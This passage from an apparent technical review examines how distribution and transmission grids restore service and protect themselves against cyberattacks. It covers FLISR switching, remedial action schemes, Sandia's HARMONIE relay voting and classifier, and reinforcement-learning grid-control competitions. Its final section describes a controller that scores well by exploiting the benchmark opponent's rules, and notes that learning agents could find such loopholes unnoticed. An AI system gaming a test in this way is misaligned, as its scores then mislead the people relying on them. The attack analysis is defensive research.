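On a large network, the software may have many possible switching plans. *A Two-Stage Service Restoration Method for Electric Power Distribution Systems* (2020) identifies the restoration step as the part of FLISR that needs the most computation. The usual objective, which Gao and Sun, in *Robust Restoration from Cyber-Physical Attacks in Active Distribution Grids with Grid-Edge IBRs*, also adopt, is to leave as little load as possible without power:

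minimise Σ (1 − yᵢ)Dᵢ

Dᵢ is the demand at bus i, and yᵢ is 1 if that bus gets power and 0 if it doesn't. As in the islanding problem, zᵢⱼ is 1 if the line between buses i and j is closed, and pᵢⱼ is the power flowing along it. The line limits and the balance at each bus carry over from that problem. A plan also has to satisfy these constraints:

- **Isolation.** zᵢⱼ = 0 for every line that connects the isolated part to the rest.
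- **Voltage.** On a closed line, vᵢ² − vⱼ² = 2(rᵢⱼpᵢⱼ + xᵢⱼqᵢⱼ), where v is voltage, q is reactive power, and r and x are the line's resistance and reactance. Every voltage must stay within its limits.
- **Radiality.** The closed lines form no loops, and Σ zᵢⱼ = N − S, where N is the number of buses with power and S is the number of separate sources.

The voltage equation approximates the drop along a line and neglects losses. It matters because a plan can keep every line within its rating and still leave the voltage too low at the end of a long feeder.

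The software usually can't switch each customer on or off separately. *Load Block Modeling in Distribution Systems* (2026) argues that it is often unrealistic to assume individual control of loads. Customers between the same switches form a block that gains or loses power together. If a hospital needs 0.5 MW but its whole block needs 2 MW, the software has to find 2 MW unless the hospital has its own switch.

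Several plans may restore the same load. *Multi-Objective Power Supply Restoration in Distribution Networks* ranks the goals in this order: keep the network operating normally, restore as much load as possible, use as few switch movements as possible, and reduce losses. Limiting switch movements matters even more after an attack, because each additional switch is another device that must respond correctly to commands.

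### Results on working feeders

In the 266 operations that the U.S. Department of Energy studied, some utilities let the software switch by itself, while others required an operator to validate the plan first. Automatic switching typically took less than a minute, but validation could extend this to five minutes or more. The table compares the outages with the utilities' estimates of what would have happened without FLISR.

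| Who authorised the switching? | Reduction in customers interrupted | Reduction in customer-minutes without power |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 55% | 53% |
| Operator | 35% | 47% |

The difference in the first column partly reflects how interruptions are defined. The industry counts only outages of five minutes or longer, so restoring a customer's power after six minutes instead of four adds an interruption to the count. The disadvantage of approval is much smaller when measured in minutes without power. The comparison is also partly between different utilities and feeders, so even the six-point gap can't be attributed to approval alone.

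The Department of Energy also gives totals of about 270,000 interruptions and 38 million customer-minutes avoided, but its detailed tables add up to only about 208,000 and 18 million, so the percentages are safer to use.

More recent figures come from the utilities themselves. According to Entergy's *Self-healing networks improve reliability for more than 500,000 customers*, 293 automatic operations in 2025 avoided 188,792 customer interruptions and 24.3 million minutes without power. That is about 640 customers per operation and a little over two hours per interruption. T&D World's *Duke Energy's Smart, Self-Healing Technology Avoids More Than 280,000 Extended Power Outages* reports similar claims from Duke Energy Florida, including restoration in less than a minute.

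These are good results for ordinary faults. In the Department of Energy's study, trees and other vegetation caused a quarter of the outages, equipment failures 18% and accidents 9%. Unlike these causes, an attacker could also alter the neighbouring feeder's readings or reopen the tie switch after it has closed.

### What changes when the cause is an attack?

If an attacker opens a switch remotely, the line beyond it may be undamaged. No fault current has flowed, so FLISR software can't locate the problem from sensor readings. Closing the same switch would restore everyone's power, but the attacker could open it again. It is safer to leave that switch open and supply the customers through equipment the attacker can't control, if the defenders can tell which equipment that is.

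False measurements can make the outage larger. In the feeder example, suppose an attacker changes feeder B's load reading from 7 MW to 4 MW. The software calculates 6 MW of spare capacity and transfers sections 3 and 4. Feeder B now carries 11 MW, above its 10 MW limit. If its relay trips, its original customers lose power too, and the outage grows from 6 MW to 13 MW.

False switch positions are just as dangerous. If a tie is closed but appears open, the software can create a loop. On the transmission network, a line that is open but appears closed makes the outage factors wrong. In the three-line example, the software would calculate that opening one line leaves two carrying 150 MW each, but the only line left would actually carry all 300 MW.

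An attack can also remove the backup supply as well as the original. FLISR needs another path to a working substation. A tie between two feeders from the same substation doesn't help if an attacker has opened all the breakers there, as attackers could do in Ukraine in 2015. Ties to a different substation are more useful, but that substation's equipment may use the same control system and accept the same stolen logins.

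The defender's own isolation measures can also hinder rerouting. FLISR depends on messages to switches along the feeder, and the utilities in the Department of Energy's study concluded that this communication network had to be more resilient than the power network. NSTAR, a Massachusetts utility, found that poor radio coverage could prevent its automatic switches from working. If defenders block remote commands across a district to contain an intruder, they also stop the software from closing tie switches there. To reroute power, they then have to leave a trusted route open to selected switches or send crews to operate them.

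### Tests of rerouting after simulated attacks

*A Novel Algorithm for Recovering Out-of-Service Loads in Smart Distribution Systems* (Goda, Abdel-Salam and colleagues, 2025) tested a restoration program on a simulated 70-bus network with four supply feeders. Each attack opened one switch and cut off everything beyond it. The program first looked for neighbouring feeders with spare capacity. If the extra load would overload them, it moved some of their load to feeders further away. In one case, it opened two switches and closed three to restore a large group of customers.

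| Switches attacked together | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 97.6% |
| 4 | 97.1% |
| 5 | 96.4% |

The study defines these rates as the share of attack cases that the program solved, although its abstract describes them as the share of disconnected loads that regained supply. A 96.4% rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that 96.4% of the lost megawatts were restored. The reported recovery times of 190 to 199 milliseconds also seem too short for a working feeder, where communication and switching can take most of a minute.

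The bigger limitation is that the attacker only opens switches. The program still needs correct load data and switches that respond to its commands. The high recovery rates therefore show that the simulated network had enough spare capacity and ties. A network needs both to survive a real attack, but they may not be enough.

*A Comprehensive Metric for Resilience Evaluation of Power Distribution Systems* (2025) used a modified version of the IEEE 33-bus feeder. An attack disabled the line between nodes 11 and 12, and a local generator at node 18 could not supply all the customers beyond the break. Closing one tie switch raised the network's resilience score from 0.61 to 0.93. When an attack disabled two lines, closing two tie switches brought the score to 0.87. These scores can't be compared with the results from the 70-bus network because they don't measure the share of load restored.

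A restoration plan based on false load forecasts can fail even when every switch works. In a simulation in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025), an attacker falsified the forecasts for a few buses. The software divided the damaged network into four microgrids and planned to restore each in three stages. The false forecasts did not change the order in which it closed switches or reconnected loads, so an operator could not have spotted the attack from the sequence. Under the actual loads, however, some microgrids could not complete every stage within their limits. To catch this, an operator would have to compare the expected load with fresh measurements before each stage, preferably from meters not used for the forecast.

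Reconfiguration can also counter attacks that do not involve the utility's switches. In a load-altering attack, attackers raise demand through compromised customer devices, which can lower the voltage along a feeder. *Distribution System Reconfiguration to Mitigate Load Altering Attacks via Stackelberg Games* (2024) treats the choice of a new layout as a game in which one side moves first and the other responds. This approach assumes an opponent who adapts, whereas ordinary FLISR plans for a fault that stays in one place.

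### Planning when the compromised device is unknown

Gao and Sun argue that ordinary restoration methods are inadequate after an attack because they assume that the communication network works. Defenders often cannot find every compromised component soon after the attack, and the attacker can use any they miss to cause a second outage.

Inverters that share load need to communicate, so the plan connects two of them electrically only if they can also exchange messages. If an attack cuts off one inverter's communication, the software can switch that inverter off or let it supply a separate island. The second option keeps the inverter's power available, but only to customers on that island.

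Gao and Sun then allow for uncertainty about which components the attacker controls. Their program considers a range of plausible probabilities and chooses the plan with the lowest expected loss of load under the worst probabilities in that range:

minimise over plans [ maximum over plausible probabilities of the expected lost load ]

Suppose plan A would restore 4 MW through a tie switch that may be compromised, while plan B would restore 3 MW through one known to be safe. If plan A's switch is compromised, the attacker reopens it and plan A restores nothing. With a 15% chance of compromise, plan A restores 3.4 MW on average, more than plan B. But if the evidence only narrows the chance to between 5% and 40%, plan A could average as little as 2.4 MW, so a cautious program chooses plan B.

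Gao and Sun tested their method in simulations of modified 13-node and 123-node feeders. The method's advantage depends on how well the range of probabilities reflects the real attack. If the range is too narrow, the plan may rely on a compromised switch, and if it is too wide, customers may stay without power unnecessarily. In the example, a crew could remove much of the uncertainty by going to the first tie switch, disabling its remote control and closing it by hand, if the switch's protection still works.

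## How do automatic protection schemes respond to an attack?

Automatic feeder switching is too slow when an attack pushes generators out of step or makes the frequency fall. Utilities have two faster automatic protections, remedial action schemes and under-frequency load shedding. Engineers designed both for accidents, and neither normally checks whether an attacker caused the problem. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a U.S. government research centre, tried to add that check in a project called HARMONIE, which they tested on emulated grids.

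### How a remedial action scheme is built

An ordinary relay disconnects faulty equipment, while a remedial action scheme adjusts the rest of the grid so that it can run without that equipment, for instance by tripping a healthy generator. WECC divides the design of these schemes into arming criteria, initiating conditions, actions and time requirements (Hossain-McKenzie, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022, *Harmonized Automatic Relay Mitigation of Nefarious Intentional Events (HARMONIE)*).

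Each of the three parallel lines from the previous section can carry 140 MW, so the N-1 criterion limits the transfer to 280 MW. Suppose the utility wants to send 300 MW. It arms a scheme whenever the transfer exceeds 280 MW. If any one line then opens, the scheme trips a 30 MW generator at the sending end. The two remaining lines carry 135 MW each, and reserves on the receiving side replace the lost 30 MW. The scheme must act within minutes if the only danger is overheating, but within a few cycles if generators would lose synchronism.

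This scheme is event-based because a line opening triggers it directly. A parameter-based scheme acts after a large change in a measured quantity, such as voltage. A response-based scheme keeps measuring how the grid reacts and adjusts its action accordingly. Most schemes in the western North American grid respond to changes in which lines and generators are connected.

The equipment in a protection scheme may be far apart. *Using and Securing Routable GOOSE for Wide Area Protection*, by Mackiewicz, describes older schemes with devices in control centres, in the substations that detect faults and in the substations that respond. Each relay needed complex logic, which made the whole scheme hard to test. Mackiewicz, who works for a software supplier, favours combining the information in one central system. Southern California Edison also chose a centralized scheme. *How SCE is Revolutionizing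 Grid Stability with Centralized Remedial Action Schemes (CRAS)*, by Zhang and Rodriguez, presents it as a way to manage unpredictable flows from wind and solar plants. Centralizing the logic makes it easier to update, but an attacker who reaches the central system can affect many substations.

### How load shedding differs

In under-frequency load shedding, relays on selected feeders measure the frequency locally and disconnect customers when it falls below set values. The relays work without arming or a list of events, respond the same way whatever caused the fall, and keep working if an attacker cuts their communication links.

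In the island described earlier, a shortfall of 80 MW takes the frequency from 50 to 49 Hz in 1.2 seconds. If relays disconnect 50 MW of load at 49 Hz and another 50 MW at 48.8 Hz, the first step cuts the shortfall to 30 MW and slows the fall in frequency to 0.31 Hz per second. The frequency reaches 48.8 Hz about 0.6 seconds later. The second step turns the shortfall into a 20 MW surplus, and the frequency starts to recover. The relays disconnect 20 MW more than necessary because they can only shed load in fixed blocks. This calculation ignores governors and the time the breakers take to open.

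Load shedding and fast remedial actions happen too quickly for people to approve each one, so people approve the rules in advance, when they choose the settings and study their effects.

Relays that exchange messages could divide the load shedding more precisely. *Consensus Weighting of a Multi-Agent System for Load Shedding* (2020) proposes software agents that agree on how much each load bus should shed in proportion to its load. To shed a total of 30 MW, buses with loads of 60, 30 and 10 MW would shed 18, 9 and 3 MW. With an equal division, the smallest bus would have to shed its entire load. Unlike a purely local relay, this method depends on communication, which is a drawback during an attack.

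### Dependability against security

Utilities often install several relays and combine their decisions to balance dependability (acting when needed) against security (not acting when not needed). In *Next-Generation Relay Voting Scheme Design Leveraging Consensus Algorithms*, Jacobs, Summers and colleagues explain that tripping when either of two relays detects a fault favours dependability, while requiring two relays to agree favours security.

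Suppose each relay misses 2% of real faults and trips in 2% of the situations where it shouldn't, and the relays err independently. The last two columns of the table give the number of relays an attacker would have to control.

| Trip when | Missed faults | Needless trips | Relays needed to force a trip | Relays needed to block a trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only relay detects a fault | 2% | 2% | 1 | 1 |
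| Either of two does | 0.04% | 3.96% | 1 | 2 |
| Both of two do | 3.96% | 0.04% | 2 | 1 |
| Any two of three do | 0.12% | 0.12% | 2 | 2 |

Hossain-McKenzie and colleagues give 0.04% as the failure probability for two-out-of-three voting with the same 2% error rate. That is the probability that one particular pair of relays fails. Three relays form three pairs, so the correct figure is about 0.12%.

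The percentages don't apply to an attack, because relays with the same password or the same software flaw don't fail independently.

The best balance may also change during the day. *Implementation of the Security-Dependability Adaptive Voting Scheme* argues that relays should adjust it as grid conditions change. For example, when the grid is close to its limits, a needless trip may start a cascade, so there is reason to require a second vote. However, an attacker who could falsify the measurements of grid conditions might be able to weaken the protection without tampering with its relays.

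### Why attacks don't fit the plan

A preplanned scheme works well for the events its designers studied. The designers of the example scheme planned for the loss of one of the three lines. If an attacker opens two, the scheme trips its 30 MW generator as intended, but this leaves 270 MW on a line that can carry 140 MW.

Planning for every combination quickly becomes impractical. The 46 lines and transformers on the 39-bus test grid form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three, and engineers would have to study each pair and group at several levels of demand. Hossain-McKenzie, Kazerooni and colleagues (2017), in *Analytic corrective control selection for online remedial action scheme design*, conclude that a look-up table can't adequately represent cyberattacks, which are unpredictable and change as they proceed.

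The schemes also rely on accurate measurements. If an attacker makes a 300 MW transfer look like 250 MW, the example scheme does not arm, so it does nothing when a line opens. False data can also trigger an action, which lets an attacker use the scheme to attack the grid.

Some newer schemes update part of the plan. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory worked with the utilities PacifiCorp and Idaho Power on a tool that adjusts the settings of an existing scheme to current grid conditions. The tool learned from a year of SCADA data, but engineers still designed the scheme itself by hand.

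The 2017 study goes further and calculates the action during the event. Its program first works out how a change in each generator's output would affect each overloaded line:

ΔP = Ψ ΔG

ΔG lists the changes in generation, ΔP lists the resulting changes in line flow, and Ψ gives the sensitivity of each line to each generator. Lines that respond to the same generators go into one group, because relieving one of them relieves the others. The program then searches for the smallest set of generators that can control all the groups.

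Using a smaller set of generators greatly reduces the calculation. Trying ten output levels for each of ten generators requires testing 10 billion combinations, while doing so for three requires only 1,000. On simulated 24-bus and 118-bus grids that had lost compromised generators, this method reduced overloads and other limit violations more than an earlier method that chose generators near the problem. It needs correct measurements and generators that respond correctly to new commands.

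### How HARMONIE classifies a disturbance

Sandia developed HARMONIE with Texas A&M University to supplement preplanned schemes. It combines a classifier, automatic selection of grid actions, voting among relays and rerouting of communication traffic.

The final classifier takes 32 seconds of data at a time. It counts the messages between each pair of computers and averages the voltage, current and frequency readings from PMUs. The averages cover one second each and start every half second, which gives 64 steps. A transformer neural network, the type also used in language models, turns this data into two probabilities, one for a cyber disturbance and one for a power disturbance. If both are high, the classifier treats the disturbance as a combination of the two. The distinction matters because the two types need different responses, such as blocking a sender to stop an intruder or shedding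 load to relieve an overloaded line.

The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen disturbed period a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Test scores are a better guide to new cases than validation scores, because researchers use validation data to choose or adjust a model and leave test data unused until the end. All the data in the table came from emulated versions of a nine-bus grid.

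| Classifier | Training and evaluation data | Type of score | AUC, cyber | AUC, power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph and recurrent networks | 50 two-minute scenarios, 30 of them for training | Not specified | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| The same, with about three training scenarios | As above | Not specified | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Transformer comparing nearby moments | 50 two-minute scenarios | Test | 0.98 | 0.85 |
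| Transformer comparing random moments | 50 two-minute scenarios | Test | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Final transformer | 600 recordings of 32 seconds | Validation | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The scores for the graph and recurrent networks come from *Adaptive, Cyber-Physical Special Protection Schemes to Defend the Electric Grid*, by Hossain-McKenzie, Calzada and colleagues. With only three training scenarios, that classifier did little better than chance. The test scores, which the HARMONIE report repeats, come from *Deep Learning Architecture for Processing Cyber-Physical Data in the Electric Grid*, by Calzada, Hossain-McKenzie and Mao.

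The perfect scores are much weaker evidence than they look. The researchers warn that they had few recordings, ran each simulation only once and had no independent test set. They also split the recordings into training and validation sets at random, so both sets may have contained periods from the same simulations. Hoque and colleagues found that this kind of overlap inflated their own results.

Such a small set also can't measure a low false-alarm rate. About 89 of the validation recordings were undisturbed. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of normal periods would still have a 41% chance of getting all 89 right, but on a working grid it would raise about 27 false alarms a day, since a day has 2,700 periods of 32 seconds. The labels also record only that a disturbance happened at some point in the 32 seconds, so the scores don't measure how soon the classifier would have raised an alarm.

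### How autoRAS pairs a problem with an action

Engineers normally choose the action for a remedial action scheme through repeated simulations. HARMONIE's autoRAS program automates much of this work:

1. It simulates the loss of generators, transformers, lines, loads and buses, alone and in pairs, for each hour of a year's demand.
2. It keeps the cases that overload a line.
3. It groups cases with similar overloads. On the nine-bus grid, for instance, losing generation at either bus 2 or bus 3 can overload the line between buses 8 and 9.
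4. It assigns each group an action, such as shedding load, reducing generation or switching a line.

The researchers then tested the suggested actions in a separate simulation. Some lines stayed overloaded because the program had ignored reactive power. Including it improved the results, but overloads remained in some cases, and the researchers suggested calculating another round of actions to address them. The version with grouping also worked only for single losses, which is a serious limitation against an attacker who can open several breakers at once.

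### Voting when a relay may be compromised

In ordinary relay voting, relays compare their decisions to trip. HARMONIE's relays also compare their estimates of the grid's state, and any relay can call a vote. Each relay calculates what the group should do and sends its answer to the others. The relay that has to act waits for enough matching answers. If it then fails to act, the others can vote on a secondary action.

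To agree on a measured value, each relay repeatedly combines its own estimate with those of its neighbours:

x[k+1] = A(p x[k] + (1 − p) y[k])

Here x[k] lists the relays' estimates at step k, and y[k] lists their new readings. The matrix A sets how much weight each relay gives the others, and p sets the weight given to older estimates.

Averaging alone doesn't protect against false values. If two relays report 100 MW, a compromised third reports 160 MW and all have equal weight, the average is 120 MW. HARMONIE's relays therefore exclude any relay whose value differs from their own by more than 10%, which brings the average back to 100 MW. An attacker who reports 109 MW stays within the limit and still shifts the average to 103 MW.

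In an emulated test on the nine-bus grid, one relay misreported its value, and the other relays detected and excluded it. However, the check has to make exceptions for relays that contribute new measurements. In the load-shedding test, the relays measured different loads, which naturally varied, so differences between their readings did not indicate a fault.

Agreement is harder when compromised relays can stay silent or send different answers to different relays. Computer scientists call such failures Byzantine. Suppose a group has n relays and up to f are compromised. Since those f may never reply, the others must be able to decide after n − f replies. But the missing replies might belong to healthy relays with slow connections, in which case all f compromised relays are among those that did reply. That leaves n − 2f healthy replies, which outnumber the false ones only if

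n − 2f > f, or n > 3f.

The smallest group that meets this condition has 3f + 1 relays. With three relays, one of them compromised, the group must be able to decide from two replies, one of which may be false. With four relays, it can wait for three replies, at least two of which come from uncompromised relays.

Hossain-McKenzie and colleagues instead give a minimum of 2f + 1 relays to tolerate f compromised ones, or three relays to tolerate one. This can be enough if messages always arrive within a known time and the relays can detect conflicting answers from the same sender. But an attacker can delay messages by flooding the network, which was one of the attacks the project studied.

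Voting also takes time, and fast protection can't be delayed. A separate project addressed this with an array of relays called ByzSec, developed in consultation with three hardware vendors. *ByzSec* (Bonebrake, Sebastian Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) reports that the array met the performance requirements of differential protection at 345,000 volts.

A vote among relays cannot open a breaker if the relay that controls it does not act. In a two-bus simulation by Jacobs and colleagues, the frequency fell to 59.86 Hz after a generator failed and the responsible relay did not shed its load. The other relays could detect the relay's inaction because the frequency did not improve as expected, but they had no other way to disconnect the load and could only alert the operator.

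### Rerouting messages around a suspicious substation

HARMONIE can also change the path messages take to the control room. The routing program gives each link a penalty based on its delay and on how badly the readings from that part of the network fit the state estimate. It then looks for the lowest-penalty paths that don't exceed any link's capacity. Suppose a path through one substation has a delay penalty of 5 and a mismatch penalty of 10, while a longer path has penalties of 8 and 1. The program chooses the longer path because its total is 9 instead of 15.

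This can stop an intruder in one substation from altering messages that pass through it, but it doesn't correct the readings that the substation itself produces. The program also responds to false data only if the data cause some mismatch. A change too small to trigger the usual alarm may still worsen a path's score, but perfectly consistent false data would leave the score unchanged.

### What the HARMONIE experiments demonstrated

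In the main response tests, a real-time simulator calculated how the grid behaved while other software imitated its communication network. The nine-bus experiments covered three situations.

| Disturbance | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An outside attacker flooded the network | Firewall blocked the attacker | Message delays returned to about normal |
| A generator and a line failed, overloading two other lines | Shed load at two buses, using amounts from autoRAS | Overloads disappeared |
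| Flooding blocked load-shedding commands after the same failures | Blocked the attacker, then sent the commands | Load shedding worked |

The combined case is the best argument for HARMONIE's approach, because the correct grid action was useless until the firewall acted. But the researchers don't report how long the full response took, so the test can't show whether it would be fast enough to prevent instability. The flooding in the first case was also mild. Many messages had round trips of 6 to 7 milliseconds, a delay most control room commands could tolerate.

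The 39-bus experiment demonstrated much less of the system. An attacker falsified data from substation 4, causing only small changes in the readings and no serious effect on the grid. The researchers had planned to detect the attack with a state estimator, but they couldn't get it to work properly with the grid simulator. They therefore assumed that detection had succeeded and started the routing program, which isolated substation 4 and sent other traffic around it. They didn't run the machine-learning classifier on this attack.

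The experiments therefore support individual parts of HARMONIE, mostly on a very small grid. The researchers didn't test the whole chain on the 39-bus grid or use field data from a utility. They also ran out of time for planned tests of relay voting under flooding attacks. They wanted HARMONIE to choose between speed, security and selectivity (disconnecting no more than necessary) according to the type of disturbance, but left most of that work for later.

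Related work has since focused on helping operators. Sandia National Laboratories' *Protecting the grid with artificial intelligence* describes a detection project led by the same researcher, who says it will let operators find and deal with problems faster. Tech Briefs' *How AI Can Protect the Electric Grid* reports that the prototype runs on a single-board computer and uses autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to reproduce normal data. Georgia Tech (2026) reports a neural network that assesses grid security orders of magnitude faster than operators' current methods. Faster assessment could help an operator judge a proposed action in time, but it doesn't show that software should carry out the action alone.

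### Checking a command before obeying it

A relay could also check whether a command makes physical sense before opening a breaker. This would help against an attacker with a stolen login, whose commands look legitimate on the network.

Suppose the three parallel lines carry 80 MW each, and a relay receives a command to open one of them. The relay calculates that the other two would carry 120 MW each, below their 140 MW limit, and opens the line. A command to open a second line then arrives. The last line would have to carry all 240 MW, so the relay on the second line blocks the command. A simpler rule, which needs no information from other lines, is to block any remote command to open a line that carries more than 100 MW. This rule would also allow the first command and block the second.

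Both rules can fail if the two commands arrive together. Each relay still measures 80 MW on its own line and calculates that the other two lines could carry that load, so both open their breakers. To prevent this, each relay could request permission from the others before opening its breaker, with only one line allowed to open at a time. This again requires communication, and a compromised relay could deny permission or send false readings.

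The check should apply only to remote commands. If the relay itself detects a short circuit, it has to trip immediately, even if another line will overload. Operators also need a way to override a refusal, for example when a live line has fallen across a road. If the override uses the same login as the original command, an attacker can use it too. A phone call to the substation would be safer, but it only works if someone is there to answer.

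## How well do learning systems and AI agents choose grid actions?

Engineers can't prepare a remedial action for every combination of breakers that an attacker might open, and calculating one during the attack may take too long. A learning system does much of the computation in advance, by training on a simulated grid, so it can choose an action quickly when something happens. However, a 2026 controller that optimised and simulated its actions on the spot kept a simulated 118-bus grid running through about nine in ten test weeks with attacks, and adding learned components to it brought no measurable benefit.

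### Why there are too many choices to check

Operators can change a grid's layout by rearranging connections inside substations, as well as by opening and closing lines. Many substations have two busbars, which are the conductors that join lines, generators and loads. Moving some connections to the second busbar splits the substation in two and reroutes power without changing any generation. A substation with d connections has 2ᵈ⁻¹ distinct arrangements, counting mirror images once. Six connections therefore give 32 arrangements, and ten such substations give 32¹⁰, or about a thousand trillion, combinations.

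Competitions for grid-switching programs limit how much a program can change at once. Even so, *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that the grid in one 2020 competition offered more than 70,000 actions. Testing every sequence of two actions would take almost 57 days at one millisecond per sequence.

### What the agent is trained to do

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. Four terms describe the task in Marot and colleagues' competition:

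- **State:** what the agent observes, such as the flow on every line, the generation and demand at every bus, and which lines are open.
- **Action:** a change to a substation's arrangement, a line or a generator's output. The agent can also do nothing.
- **Reward:** a number the agent receives after each step. Training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible over time.
- **Episode:** one complete run, here a week divided into 2,016 steps of five minutes. It ends early if the grid fails.

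The choice of reward determines what the agent will sacrifice. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, compared several rewards on a simulated 14-bus grid. One of them was

R = exp(−u − 0.5n)

where n is the number of disconnected lines. As long as no line is overloaded, u is the loading of the busiest line minus 0.5, or zero if that is negative. Suppose the busiest line is at 98% of its limit and every line is in service. The reward is exp(−0.48), or 0.62. If opening another line would bring the highest loading down to 70%, the reward would be exp(−0.2 − 0.5), or 0.50. The agent therefore gets more for leaving the grid close to its limit. A simpler reward of 1 for every step the grid survives treats the two situations as equal, unless one of them leads to a failure later.

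| Reward | What the agent may sacrifice | Average peak survival, out of 8,064 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step survived | Operating costs, spare capacity | 7,937 (98%) |
| Low line loading and few open lines | Line openings that would relieve the grid | 7,486 (93%) |
| Low energy losses | Spare capacity | 6,705 (83%) |
| Weighted mix of costs, overloads, spare capacity and closeness to the normal layout | Survival, when the goals conflict | 4,484 (56%) |

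The middle column is an inference from the formulas. The comparison is also a little unfair to the low-loss reward, because training with it was so slow that the runs did not finish in the time allowed.

Under the rules of the 2020 competition, an episode ended as soon as any substation lost its load. An agent that cut off one district to save the rest therefore failed, just like one that blacked out the whole grid. As a result, the agents had no reason to learn load shedding, or any islanding that leaves some customers without power.

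### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

The French transmission operator RTE helped organise the Learning to Run a Power Network competition series, which began in 2019. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) describes the first grid, which had 20 lines and 5 generators. The winning agent used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much future reward each action will bring.

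In 2020, the competition's grid grew to 59 lines and 22 generators, and one of the two tracks added an opponent program that disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. An agent scored 0 for doing nothing and 80 for keeping the grid running through every test week. The other 20 points were for reducing energy losses, and no agent earned any. Baidu's agent won the track with 59.3, while the organisers' rule-based program scored about 25. Nine of the 24 test weeks remained unfinished, nearly all of them in winter, when demand was highest.

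Learning seemed to help at that stage. Huawei's second-placed team first built a search guided by expert rules, which scored 40 to 45. A neural network trained to imitate that search scored 40, and reinforcement learning then raised its score to nearly 50. But on the other track, where agents faced unfamiliar mixes of renewable energy, a simple program that simulated 200 preselected actions came second with 49.3, against 51.1 for the winner. Marot and colleagues note that every learned agent among the leaders simulated its proposed actions before choosing one.

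Training against an opponent may make an agent more robust. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) compared a leading agent from a competition without an opponent to agents from a later competition track that had one. The earlier agent's score fell much more sharply when it faced the opponent. The agents came from different teams, though, so training against an opponent may not be the only reason.

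The organisers kept the opponent fairly mild because they worried that a more aggressive one would turn the competition into an unrealistic game. In 2021, the opponent attacked about once a day, at random times, and never made several attacks together, according to *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021). This was sensible for a test of everyday operation, but the scores are weak evidence of how agents would handle an attack like the one in Ukraine in 2015, when attackers opened breakers at dozens of substations within half an hour.

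### Searching ahead on a small grid

Zetto and colleagues got their best result by adapting AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. The winner of the 2022 grid competition had used the same approach. When a line passes 98% of its limit, the program builds a tree of possible action sequences and simulates where each leads. To decide which action to explore next, it picks the one with the highest value of

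Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Q is the action's average reward so far, and P is a neural network's estimate of how promising the action is. The program has tried this action n times and all actions N times in total, and c sets how much the search explores.

Suppose c is 1 and the program has tried action A 80 times and action B 20 times. A has an average reward of 0.9 and a P of 0.3, which gives 0.9 + 0.3 × 10/81, or about 0.94. B has a lower average, 0.8, but a P of 0.7, which gives 0.8 + 0.7 × 10/21, or about 1.13. The program explores B next, because it has tried B less often and the network gives B a higher P.

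| Controller on the 14-bus grid | Share of the run survived |
|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 1.1% |
| Do nothing | 10.5% |
| PPO, changing generation only | 20.7% |
| PPO, changing the layout only | 40.3% |
| Best version of PPO | 91.8% |
| Tree search with the survival reward | 98.4% |

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard learning method that improves an agent in small steps. Its best version also used expert rules, such as when to intervene. The last two figures average the best point in each of four training runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance.

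The search may matter more than the neural network. A version that searched without guidance from a neural network survived 7,220 steps, compared with 7,250 for the guided version, and needed less training. Zetto and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough for running a grid, and ask whether researchers should work on better search instead of more complex learned policies.

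### The 2026 benchmark

Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, entered the 2026 edition, whose simulated grid had 118 buses, 186 lines and 62 generators. Their controller does not use a learned rule. When it expects an overload, it works in three steps:

1. It gathers candidate actions from a library of 907 substation arrangements, from line outage distribution factors and from an optimisation program that adjusts generation, storage and renewable output.
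2. It simulates the next ten minutes for each candidate and scores the result by overloads, wasted renewable energy and the cost of shifting generation.
3. It takes the best candidate and adds actions in other regions if they improve the score.

The controller completed 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test and was one of the five top-ranked entries. It made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds. The researchers also ran it on 764 weeks of their own, with and without some of its parts:

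| Controller on the 118-bus grid | Weeks completed, out of 764 |
|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 (92%) |
| Without opening lines to prevent attacks | 679 (89%) |
| Without an existing optimisation program that it uses | 631 (83%) |
| Do nothing | 152 (20%) |
| Only reconnect lines | 92 (12%) |
| That optimisation program alone | 70 (9%) |

The optimisation program did badly alone, mainly because it proposed changes in generation that the power stations couldn't deliver. It was valuable inside the controller because a simulation checked each proposal first.

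Krame Kadurha and colleagues also tried adding learned components. One suggested extra actions, but any improvement was too small for their tests to detect. Another ranked the candidate actions and at best equalled the hand-written formula. A third chose actions directly and did worse after training than before it. The researchers limit their conclusion to the models they tried, and Huawei's 2020 result supports that caution. For now, there is little evidence that a utility wanting a fast switching program needs a learned one.

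### A defence that works only against this opponent

In the trick mentioned in the table's second row, the controller keeps one attackable line disconnected in each region to prevent attacks. The benchmark's opponent can attack 22 lines in three regions. In each region, it waits about 30 hours on average, then takes out one line for about two hours. The most heavily loaded line is four times as likely to be the target as the least loaded. But the opponent cancels its attack if any attackable line in that region is already out of service. The trick cut the number of attacks over the 764 weeks from 2,378 to 62.

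A real attacker would pick another line, and the grid would have fewer paths left to carry the power, as the researchers acknowledge. Opening those lines accounts for only a small part of the controller's success, since it still completed 89% of the weeks without doing so. But it shows how a good score can come from knowing the opponent's rules, and a learning agent could find such a loophole without its designers noticing.

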